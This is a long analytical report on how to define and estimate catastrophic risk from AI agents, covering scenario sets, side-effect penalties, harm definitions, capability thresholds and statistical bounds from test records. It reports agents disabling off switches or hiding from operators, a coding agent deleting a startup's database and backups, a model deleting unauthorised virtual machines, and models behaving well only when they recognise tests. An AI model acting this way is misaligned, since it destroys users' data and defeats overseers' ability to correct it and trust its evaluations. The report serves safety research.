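| The blackout lasts a week | 1 in 10,000 | $20 billion to $30 billion |
| It begins in a named region in the second week of July | 1 in 5 million | $24 billion to $26 billion |

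The top row is too broad for anyone to price, since it covers everything from a blackout on one street to a continental disaster. An insurer could price the bottom row quite accurately, but the event will almost certainly never happen as described. For a loss of $25 billion, the average annual cost is $5,000 for the bottom row and $2.5 million for the row above it. An insurer that used the detailed scenario's probability for any week-long blackout would therefore undercharge by a factor of 500.

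People also make the opposite mistake of judging an event more likely when a cause is added to it. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. Other forecasters, asked about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, gave a higher probability on average. The second probability cannot be higher, because every invasion followed by a break includes a break. The invasion made the break easier to believe by supplying a reason for it.

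An analyst can use the detailed version to estimate the loss and the broad version to estimate the probability. In the blackout example, the analyst would estimate the loss from the July blackout and multiply it by the chance of any week-long blackout of that size. This works only if the July blackout is typical of such blackouts, so the analyst should also estimate the loss from a winter one. Carpenter and colleagues ask which details are "sufficient" to judge severity and frequency, but do not answer the question. A reasonable rule is to keep a detail only if changing it would noticeably change the loss.

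Extra detail creates another problem when analysts model how a scenario unfolds. At a 2026 workshop of 22 experts organised by Jackson and colleagues, participants doubted that complex models were worth building from the poor data available. A model with many steps looks precise, but its results can depend heavily on guesses about each step.

### Design-basis accidents and Fukushima

Nuclear regulators have long required plants to withstand a fixed set of scenarios, called design-basis accidents, without endangering the public. The best-known is a sudden, complete break in the largest cooling pipe. The designer must show that the emergency cooling would still work even if one of its components failed at the same time. Engineers can check whether a design meets this requirement without agreeing on how likely the break is.

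Regulators who rely on a scenario set may demand little protection against anything outside it. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the Japanese grid. The operating reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, as the designers had planned. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami more than twice as high as the operator had allowed for flooded most of the generators and much of the electrical equipment, and three reactor cores melted. Under Japanese design guidelines, engineers had not needed to plan for a long loss of power, on the assumption that someone would soon repair the lines or the generators.

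The height of the wave was therefore only part of the problem. Engineers had counted on at least some of the plant's generators working, but one flood disabled nearly all of them. The single generator that kept running, at reactor 6, was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood in a separate building, a design that did not require anyone to predict a 14-metre wave. Operators used it to save reactors 5 and 6.

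In 2012 American regulators ordered nuclear plants to prepare for a loss of all alternating-current power, whatever the cause. Plants now keep portable pumps and generators on hand. Because the planning starts from the loss of power, it also covers causes that nobody has described. Someone assessing the grid agent could do the same by assuming that the agent can no longer be trusted, whatever the reason, and asking whether the operators could still run the grid.

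A scenario set can also omit whole categories of cause. According to the U.S. Treasury's 2024 report, American regulators began requiring plant-by-plant risk examinations in 1988. These covered equipment failures, earthquakes and windstorms, but left out deliberate attacks. Regulators could have imagined terrorism in 1988, so this omission was a decision about scope.

### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

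The Brookhaven Report of 1957 examined just three accidents at an imaginary reactor 30 miles from a city. Its estimates ranged from 0 to 3,400 deaths and from $500,000 to about $7 billion in property damage. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 replaced these few scenarios with systematic event trees and fault trees. It found that serious accidents were more likely than people had believed but would do much less harm outside the plant. It also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe break that was the main focus of the design rules.

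The study's critics worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a review group, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, which addressed this complaint in its 1978 report. The group agreed that event trees and fault trees cannot be complete in a mathematical sense. As a more practical standard, it said analysts should be able to show with reasonable assurance that they have omitted only small contributions to the risk. The group supported the method but concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

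Two months later, a small leak that operators misread led to the accident at Three Mile Island. The study had examined plants of a different design, but it had correctly identified this kind of accident as an important danger. Its scenario set was useful in this way even though it was incomplete and nobody could rely on its total.

Reactor analysts may be able to meet the Lewis group's standard, because nearly every route to a public disaster involves damage to the core. An open-ended agent has no equivalent of the core, so it is hard to see how anyone could show that the missing scenarios add little to the total risk.

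### What a lower bound can and cannot support

The experts at the 2026 workshop reached a similar conclusion about catastrophic misuse of AI, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and about some forms of loss of control. Any model of these risks has to focus on a small part of a very large range of scenarios, so many current methods may give only a lower bound, a value that the true risk is unlikely to fall below. Jackson and colleagues add that no objective criteria exist for deciding when a scenario set is sufficient. Coverage is partial even in cybersecurity, which has detailed catalogues of attacks, and it is harder still to judge for loss of control, which has no historical examples.

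A risk total from an incomplete list of scenarios may not be a lower bound on the true risk. Leaving out scenarios can only lower the total, but experts can also overestimate the probabilities of the scenarios they include, which could push the total above the true risk.

Suppose a regulator tolerates at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that an agent causes more than 50 deaths. An analyst lists two mutually exclusive scenarios, a blackout caused by the agent's mistake (1 in 60,000) and a blackout caused by an intruder (1 in 300,000). If these probabilities are right, their combined probability is 1 in 50,000.

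The analyst can say with confidence that the mistake is five times as likely as the intrusion, and that the company should probably deal with it first. Discovering a third scenario would not change that comparison. But the analyst can't say that the agent meets the limit, because the two scenarios give only a lower bound on the total risk. If the unlisted scenarios add 1 in 5,000, the agent exceeds the limit by a factor of more than two, and the list doesn't rule this out. A lower bound can only show that a system is too dangerous. If the two scenarios had added up to 1 in 2,000, for example, the agent would have failed regardless of what the list left out.

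Comparing two agents by their totals is less reliable than comparing scenarios for one agent, because one agent's list may be more complete than the other's. A company that searches thoroughly for dangers will report a higher total than one that barely looks. A regulator who rewarded low totals would give companies a reason to stop searching.

Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different assumptions. Even if the totals differ, the same protective measure may help most in each model, and that could be enough for a decision. They think setting a limit on risk may require conservative assumptions and upper-bound estimates. Adding models does not automatically supply an upper bound, because models that all omit the same scenario can produce similar estimates that are far too low.

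### When a few scenarios can stand for many

Defenders of scenario sets can reply that no one needs to list every accident because each scenario represents a class, as "pipe break" does in a reactor study. Jackson and colleagues review one approach that sorts risks by attacker, target and method of attack, then selects representative scenarios to model. Carpenter and colleagues also accept that analysts must group similar pathways into categories, such as attacks on energy systems.

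The reply holds when every scenario in the class has to get past the same safeguard, and the chosen scenario tests that safeguard at least as severely as any other would. Suppose a purchasing agent's bank refuses payments beyond $500 a day. One determined attempt to overspend tests the limit for every scenario, whether the cause is theft, a software error or a dishonest supplier. The test covers only losses through that account, not losses from promises the agent might make by email.

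It is easy to misjudge which scenario is the most severe. The slow leak at Three Mile Island gave the operators time to make things worse, whereas a large pipe break happens so fast that automatic systems handle most of the response. Regulators had assumed that a plant able to survive the largest break could also survive a smaller leak. In a milder example from the terrorism exercises, larger American insurers received no government money in the Las Vegas, Atlanta and Newark scenarios but received $1.1 billion in the Ashburn scenario. Someone who saw only the first three might have concluded that these insurers never receive any.

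Agents create a further difficulty because an agent blocked from the representative route may find another. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that an AI system can discover and exploit failure modes its designers did not know about. The bank's limit holds up better than most safeguards because the bank enforces it from outside the agent, but the test did not cover an agent that can open a second account.

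## Definitions based on irreversibility and loss of control instead of particular harms

Every scenario set leaves out accidents that nobody has imagined. Some researchers try to cover those accidents too by measuring a property that catastrophes share, such as being impossible to undo. But judging whether an event can be undone requires choosing a state of the world to return to, and that choice often determines the result.

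Three cases help to compare the proposals:

- A hospital's main disk has failed. An agent with orders to free storage space deletes the only backup of the patients' records.
- An agent runs a vaccination campaign that eradicates a disease.
- An agent managing an electricity grid detects an overload that it could stop by disconnecting one line. It does nothing, and ten million people lose power.

Most people would hold the deletion and the blackout against the agent, but not the vaccination campaign.

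### States that can no longer be reached

An action is irreversible if nothing anyone does afterwards can restore the earlier state. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, turned this idea into a number for agents that learn by trial and error. They measured how easily an agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ]

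N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1 that makes slow routes count for less. E averages over chance events, and "max" means the agent acts as well as it can. If γ is 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

The obvious penalty is 1 − R(current state; baseline state), where the baseline is the state used for comparison. But this penalty hits its maximum as soon as the agent breaks one vase for good, so the agent has no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over the set S of all possible states:

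d = (1 ÷ |S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

Suppose a computer holds n files, which an agent can delete but not recreate. There are 2ⁿ possible states, all reachable at the start. Deleting one file puts half of them out of reach, so d is 0.5. Deleting two gives 0.75, and deleting ten gives 0.999, so the measure barely distinguishes losing ten files from losing a thousand. It also penalizes deleting a holiday photo as much as deleting a file of hospital records. Krakovna and colleagues suggested giving some states more weight, but choosing the weights is much like building a severity scale.

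Ordinary useful work also requires some permanent changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. Krakovna and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of d from the agent's reward for its task, so that a large enough benefit could justify a permanent change.

### What the early experiments showed about baselines

Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in small grids, training each agent for 10,000 episodes and averaging the results over 20 runs. In one grid, a conveyor belt carried a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, agents using relative reachability took the dish off the belt, because the customer eating the sushi would be irreversible.

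Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. In a second grid, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. Some agents with this baseline collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if they had never acted.

A third baseline, stepwise inaction, compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Agents using it with relative reachability left the sushi alone and kept the vase safe. To detect delayed damage, they had to simulate what would happen if they took no further action.

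The stepwise inaction baseline still fails when doing nothing is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving a car on a winding road. If it stopped steering, the car would crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds nothing to the penalty. Similarly, the grid agent receives no penalty for ignoring the overload, because the baseline is also to do nothing.

### Changes in what the agent can still achieve

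Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measured achievable goals instead of reachable states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals that serve only as measuring instruments. The penalty for action a in situation s is

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could still earn on auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The agent's adjusted reward is

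R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) ÷ SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the real task, λ sets the degree of caution, and SCALE is typically the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Suppose the hospital's storage agent has two auxiliary goals, restoring the patients' records and storing new scans. The values below are invented except for λ, which is 0.67, the default in the experiments. SCALE is 8 + 2 = 10.

| Action | Restoring records | Storing scans | Penalty | Task reward | Adjusted reward |
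|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the backup | 1 | 4 | 7 + 2 = 9 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Compress old logs | 8 | 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.8 | 0.73 |

Without a penalty, the agent deletes the backup. With λ between 0.25 and 8, it compresses the logs, and above 8 it does nothing.

The extra room for scans raises the penalty even though it is an improvement. Turner and colleagues counted gains as well as losses because an agent about to be shut down can increase what it can later achieve by hiding from its operators, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues that used inaction as the baseline, agents penalised only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents penalised for any change did not. But penalising gains also means a large penalty for eradicating a disease.

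Turner and colleagues ran 50 trials in five small grids, with 6,000 training episodes per trial and usually 30 randomly generated auxiliary goals. Even five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour, which suggests that an agent's abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. But the version without a planning model failed the off-switch test. Its penalty was based on comparing disabling the switch now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. The penalty was therefore only 1, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would have given 250. A slow catastrophe could go unpenalised for the same reason.

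With random goals, designers don't have to list harms, but they still have to describe the world. If the agent's model contains disks and files but no patients, none of the goals can concern patients. Designers can describe a small grid completely because they know every object in it, but nobody knows everything an open-ended agent might affect.

### Reversibility ratings for language-model agents

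The exact form of relative reachability is impractical beyond small grids, because it compares all pairs of states. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the attainable-utility penalty to language-model agents by replacing the Q values with scores from any set of overseers, such as smaller models.

Other researchers rate individual actions by how reversible they are. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's own information, which developers can always roll back, from its changes to the outside world, which they can only partly undo. *POLAR* (2026) scores an agent's commands from 0 to 1. A command with an exact inverse keeps its full weight, one that can only be compensated for loses part of it, and one with external side effects scores 0.

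Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 software tools for agents into five classes. They put 62% in the lowest class, which covers tools that only read data, and 21% in the highest, which includes sending content to outsiders. Exact restoration has three requirements in their scheme:

- a full record of the earlier state exists;
- the person or agent responsible can restore it without anyone else's help;
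- no outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

These ratings depend heavily on judgement. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of them using suggestions from an AI system, the new rating matched the original in only 75 cases and was higher in 67. Some of the disagreement was about who can carry out the recovery.

The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that a coding agent erased the live data and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes rental management software. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* explains that the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data, and that one command could erase both without confirmation. PocketOS had no easy way to recover, but ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026)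 reports that the head of the hosting company then helped to restore data. The deletion was irreversible for the agent and its user but at least partly reversible for the host, so any rating of reversibility has to specify who would be reversing the harm.

Undoing an agent's action can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased whatever another person had added since the agent's edit.

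### Harm compared with what would have happened otherwise

Reachability and attainable utility both measure change, whether good or bad. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, counted only changes for the worse. Suppose action a led to outcome y. They consider each outcome y* that could have followed a default action instead, and calculate

harm = Σ P(y* under the default | a and y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

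U is how good an outcome is for the person affected.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom survive anyway. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. With either treatment, 80% of patients survive. The first does no harm, because everyone who dies would have died untreated. The second kills some patients who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 deaths per patient.

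By this measure, the vaccination campaign does no harm unless the vaccine injures someone, and benefits to other people do not cancel that injury. This is a clear advantage over the other measures, but using the measure requires a causal model of what would have happened otherwise, because outcome statistics alone are not enough to tell the two treatments apart.

The result also depends on the default action. If the default is to do nothing, the grid agent causes no harm by ignoring the overload. If the default is to follow the grid company's procedures, and these require disconnecting the line, the agent is responsible for the blackout.

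Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, object that under this approach, anyone who performs the default action can never do harm. A doctor who follows the guidelines and causes a rare, severe allergic reaction has harmed the patient. Beckers and colleagues instead use a default level of well-being, and say an event harms someone if it causes an outcome below this level and worse than an alternative outcome. Someone who decides not to give a friend golf clubs does no harm, because the friend had no reason to expect them, but an American diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter. Customers of a grid company expect electricity, so by this test the agent's inaction harmed them.

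Beckers and colleagues also deal with cases where a second cause would have produced the same loss if the first had not. Suppose a fire would have destroyed the hospital's backup a minute after the agent deleted it. The records would have been lost anyway, so simply comparing what happened with what would have happened without the deletion shows no harm. Their method holds fixed the fact that the fire did not destroy the backup, since it was already gone. With that fact fixed, the backup would have survived without the deletion, so the deletion caused the loss. This matters when several agents share a system, because otherwise one agent's damage would not count as harm if another agent was about to do the same.

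Richens and colleagues reply that this definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions, and that it is too hard to compute except in simple causal models. Beckers and colleagues agree that it is hard to compute in general, but expect the models people need to be small. A small model may be enough for a dispute about one car crash, but is much less likely to be enough for an open-ended agent. Richens and colleagues' formula also requires a causal model, and nobody has one for such an agent.

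### Acting without authority or beyond correction

The last proposal defines a catastrophe by whether the agent exceeded its permissions or people lost the ability to stop and correct it, regardless of the damage. California's "evading control" clause is a legal version, and the *Loss of Control Playbook* sorts scenarios partly by how hard the agent is to stop. Assessors need a record of what the agent was allowed to do, a log of what it did, and evidence that its operators could still intervene.

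OpenAI already looks for such behaviour in its own models. Its "severity 3" category, as quoted by the AI security company NeuralTrust, covers actions that a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as disabling monitoring or deleting cloud data without approval. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The model could not find them, so it picked three others without asking and removed working files from them.

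In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) builds human control into the agent's goals. The agent must prioritize them in this order: deferring to people, preserving access to its off switch, telling the truth, keeping its impact low, and doing its task. Any agents it creates must also obey shutdown commands.

Unauthorised action is a useful warning sign because assessors can detect it before anyone gets hurt. As a definition of catastrophe, it is too broad because it includes an agent that moves a file without permission, and too narrow because it excludes one that deletes a hospital's backup on a manager's careless orders.

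The table applies all four ideas to the three cases, on the assumption that the operating procedures protect backups, require the grid agent to stop overloads, and do not call for a vaccination campaign.

| Definition | Backup deleted | Disease eradicated | Overload ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost reachability, compared with the starting state | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Lost reachability, compared with doing nothing | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
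| Change in achievable goals, compared with doing nothing | Counts | Counts | Does not count |
| Harm, compared with doing nothing | Counts | Only vaccine injuries count | Does not count |
| Harm, compared with following procedures | Counts | Only vaccine injuries count | Counts |
| Action outside authority | Depends on permission | Depends on permission | Counts only if the agent had a duty to act |

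Only the comparison with procedures gives the answers most people would want. But people have to write procedures in advance, and those procedures may not cover a situation that nobody foresaw. The default level of well-being that Beckers and colleagues propose partly avoids this problem, because people can expect to have electricity and medical records without knowing how they might lose them.

None of these definitions sets a level of severity. Every accidental death is irreversible, and so is the loss of a single photo. To define a catastrophic event, an analyst still has to add a cut-off, such as more than 50 deaths.

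### Capability thresholds

AI companies mostly use a different substitute for a list of harms, the capability threshold. A threshold is an ability that would make a catastrophe possible, and the company promises extra safeguards once a model has it. The company can test for the ability before release, without predicting which bank or hospital someone would attack. Jackson and colleagues describe a related tradition of "red lines", which draws on the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines. Such bans rule out some risks as unacceptable in themselves instead of managing them.

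OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the first model the company treated as High. The model passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on flawed web applications, and multi-step attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI considers passing these tests necessary but not sufficient to establish High capability, partly because the simulated network had no active defenders. It still applied the safeguards for High models because it could not rule out that the model had this capability. This precaution is sensible because unnecessary safeguards cause some inconvenience, whereas leaving out necessary ones could help an attacker.

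The main objection is that an ability is a source of risk, not a measure of its size. Suppose a model succeeds in 10% of the attacks it attempts, and safeguards let through 1% of hostile requests. With 10,000 hostile requests a year, we should expect ten successful attacks a year. If the company offers the same model only to vetted customers, who make 100 hostile requests a year, we should expect one successful attack every ten years. The model's ability is the same in both cases, and neither figure includes how much damage each attack does.

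OpenAI partly accepts this point. It notes in its GPT-5.6 card that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and it places safeguards along that chain. Stelling and colleagues want companies to go further by pairing each warning level with a required level of protection and using a risk model to show that the remaining risk is tolerable. This would make thresholds much more informative, but companies would again have to estimate probability and severity, which thresholds let them avoid.

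Thresholds for dangerous abilities also miss accidents that require no special ability. PocketOS lost its database and backups to a single delete command.

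## What tests and a record without catastrophes can show

If an agent has completed a million tasks without causing a catastrophic event, that record is evidence about every possible cause, including causes nobody has thought of, because a catastrophe from any cause would have ended the record. No set of test scenarios can provide evidence this broad. But such a record is weak evidence that rare catastrophes won't happen.

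### The rule of three

Let p be the probability that one task causes a catastrophic event. If p is the same for every task and the tasks are independent, the chance that n tasks all pass without such an event is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

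A million tasks without a catastrophe therefore put the 95% upper bound at three events per million tasks. If customers then give the agent a billion tasks a year, a rate at that bound would mean 3,000 catastrophic events a year. The true number could also be zero, and a million tasks are too few to tell. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate, the method sets the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this agent's rate is below three per million.

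Counting tasks instead of years makes the bound look better than it is. Suppose agents have completed a billion tasks a year for two years, and no event has killed more than 50 people. The bound is 3 ÷ 2 billion, or 1.5 events per billion tasks. At a billion tasks a year, that is 1.5 events a year, the same as dividing 3 by two years. If use grows tenfold, the bound becomes 15 events a year. A regulator who tolerates a 1-in-10,000 chance per year would have to wait about 30,000 years at constant use, without such an event, for the bound to fall that low.

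### How far the prior decides the answer

Many people want a best estimate of p instead of a bound. To get one, a Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of p, and updates it using the record.

Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely before seeing any results. After n tasks without an event, Laplace's rule puts the chance of an event on the next task at 1 ÷ (n + 2). Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior with more weight near 0 and 1, which gives 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Laplace's prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary task with an event and one without to the record, and Jeffreys' prior is equivalent to adding half of each.

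The table compares them with two other priors after a million clean tasks. One treats every order of magnitude from 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 as equally likely. The other gives a 50% chance that the agent cannot cause a catastrophe at all and otherwise uses Laplace's prior.

| Prior | Estimated events per million tasks | 95% upper bound per million tasks | Chance of at least one event in the next billion tasks |
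|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1 | 3 | 99.9% |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 1.9 | 97% |
| Equal weight on each order of magnitude | 0.05 | 0.26 | 34% |
| 50% chance that p is exactly zero | 0.000001 | 0 | 0.0001% |

When the record contains no failures, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of prior. All four rows use the same record. The Laplace and Jeffreys estimates differ only by a factor of two, but the estimates in the table span a factor of a million, and the last column runs from near certainty to near impossibility. If the agent had failed 100 times in the million tasks, the Laplace and Jeffreys estimates would agree to within 1%, and the other two priors would give nearly the same answer.

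I would not use Laplace's rule for catastrophes. Before the first task, it treats a probability of catastrophe per task between 0.5 and 1 as a serious possibility, which nobody believes about an agent that books flights. It also gives "more than 50 deaths" and "more than 1,000 deaths" the same probability if neither has happened, which is the same flaw as giving every unknown outcome a probability of one half.

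### Why engineers cannot test their way to one in a billion

Aircraft designers faced this problem long before AI developers, because regulators tolerate a catastrophic failure only about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing that a system meets this standard would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies in parallel would take about 340 years, and the test would have to start again after any change to the software.

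In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered failure probabilities of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours and concluded that no statistical method could feasibly establish probabilities that low. They also examined two apparent shortcuts.

The first is a reliability growth model. As programmers find and fix faults, the failure rate falls, and an analyst extrapolates the decline. Butler and Finelli found that these models still need too much testing.

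The second shortcut is to have separate teams write the same program. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the failures are independent, two versions fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Engineers could test each version to the easier standard and multiply the failure rates. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low rates, because checking it would require waiting for joint failures. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA, had already run a million tests on 27 versions of one program written by different students. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

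The same caution applies when one AI model monitors another, since both can make the same mistake, as in one of the 2026 break-ins.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route. Looking back later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours had prompted the paper. Their best-known result is that a program that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running for the same time again, if the analyst starts with little prior information. Laplace's prior gives this directly. After n clean tasks, the chance that the next m are also clean is

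(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1)

which is about one half when m equals n. A company that wants 99% confidence in the next million tasks would need about 99 million clean ones first.

Testing works well for modest reliability targets. Software that shuts down a reactor may need to fail less than once in 1,000 demands, and 3,000 tests without a failure are enough to show this with 95% confidence. The safety standard IEC 61508 strongly recommends statistical testing even for software in its most critical class but, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, also recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

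### Conservative Bayesian inference

Researchers at Littlewood and Strigini's university later developed a partial reply called conservative Bayesian inference. An analyst who can't defend a full prior may still be able to defend one statement about it, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most one in a billion". Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the most pessimistic result.

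Let θ be the analyst's initial confidence that p is at most ε, and suppose they want to claim that p is at most some larger value b. The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where the claim is barely false and a clean record does least to expose it. After n clean tasks,

confidence that p ≤ b = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

With ε at one in a billion and a million clean tasks, the results are as follows.

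| Claim about the rate | Starting from 90% confidence | Starting from 50% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1 in 10 million | 90.9% | 52.5% |
| At most 1 in a million | 96.1% | 73.1% |
| At most 3 in a million | 99.4% | 95.3% |

The tests noticeably raise confidence in the claim of three in a million but barely change confidence in the claim of one in 10 million.

The conclusion then depends on the grounds for the 90%. Engineers of a reactor's shutdown software can point to a short program, a strict development process and perhaps a mathematical proof. Nobody has comparable grounds for saying that an open-ended agent causes a catastrophe on fewer than one task in a billion. The method is still better than picking a convenient prior, because the analyst has to state the belief openly and others can challenge it.

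### When a million tasks are not a million trials

So far, we have assumed that the million tasks are independent trials, that people will later use the same system under the same conditions, and that every failure is noticed. All of these assumptions are doubtful for agents.

Strictly speaking, the count of tasks without a catastrophe returns to zero when a developer replaces the model, as most developers do several times a year. An analyst who thinks the new version resembles the old one might count each old task as, say, a tenth of a trial, which would raise the bound from three per million to 30 per million. But a new version can behave worse than the old one. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5 had.

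The bound is weaker if the tasks are correlated. Suppose the million tasks came from 1,000 customers, each of whom gave the agent 1,000 similar jobs. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a cluster and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.1, the million tasks count as only about 9,900 independent ones, and the bound rises a hundredfold, to about 300 per million. The correction is rough, and nobody can measure ρ for an event that has never happened.

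Correlation between failures also affects when they happen. An average of 3,000 failures a year could mean about eight a day, or none for decades and then a great many in one afternoon. The second pattern is far more dangerous. Scattered errors in hospital software might harm a few patients each, but the same error in every hospital at once could easily pass a threshold of 50 deaths. In the CrowdStrike outage, a single error spread to many organizations at once.

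Conditions change after an agent is tested, because customers connect it to new tools and find new uses for it, and attackers adapt. Many safety tests also don't involve an agent at all. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) examines tests in which researchers describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. In the paper's example, they tell the model that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it will. An agent in that situation would instead see a file browser, a fire safety policy, a stream of office messages about lunch, and one email announcing the new model. Nobody would ask it what it would do. It would have to work out for itself that the email was about its own replacement, and it could then act without telling anyone.

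Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that answering questions differs from carrying out tasks in the inputs, the possible actions, the interaction with the environment and the model's internal processing. They call their evidence preliminary and accept that the size of the gap is an open empirical question. Even so, it would be a mistake to count a million clean answers as a million clean tasks when applying the rule of three.

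**Unnoticed failures.** If people detect only a fraction d of failures, the bound becomes 3 ÷ (d × n). With 10% detection, a million apparently clean tasks are consistent with up to 30 failures per million. People would rarely miss an explosion, but they might miss a slow harm or an intrusion whose victims are unaware of it, like most of those in the summer of 2026. They probably detect nearly all events that kill more than 50 people in one place, but may not trace the deaths to an agent.

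### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro, now several model generations old, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

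A model that recognises a test may behave differently. Anthropic's simulated re-runs of the 2026 break-ins could overstate how often its newest models would knowingly attack a real company, because those models did harm only after recognising the simulation. A test could also understate how often a model would do harm, if the model behaves well because it believes someone is watching.

A simple adjustment shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model recognises a fraction r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the remaining tests say anything about its behaviour when it believes the situation is real, so the bound for such situations is

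3 ÷ [(1 − r) × n]

If the model recognises 99% of a million tests, 10,000 informative ones remain, and the bound rises from three per million to 300 per million. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no bound. Developers can make tests more realistic so that the model recognises fewer of them, but they also need to measure how many it still recognises. Asking the model is unreliable, because a model that conceals its behaviour could also conceal that it recognised a test.

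More testing eventually makes up for clustered tasks or poor detection, as long as the extra tests provide some information. It does not help with evaluation awareness if the model withholds a behaviour until it sees something that no test contains, such as a real bank balance.

### Forecasting from near failures

A model that never failed a test may still have come close. Language models normally pick each word at random from a list of weighted options, so a developer can often measure the probability of a bad answer even if the model never gives it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to predict the worst case among many more prompts than the developer has tested. Their method has six steps:

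1. Collect m prompts of the kind the model will receive after release, for example 1,000.
2. For each prompt, measure p, the probability that the answer shows the unwanted behaviour. Jones and colleagues call this the elicitation probability.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
4. Take the ten highest scores and pair each with S, the estimated fraction of prompts that score higher. For the top score S is 1 ÷ (m + 1), for the next 2 ÷ (m + 1), and so on.
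5. Fit a straight line through these ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
6. For n prompts after release, set S to 1 ÷ n. The line gives the score ψ = −(ln n + b) ÷ a, which converts back to a probability.

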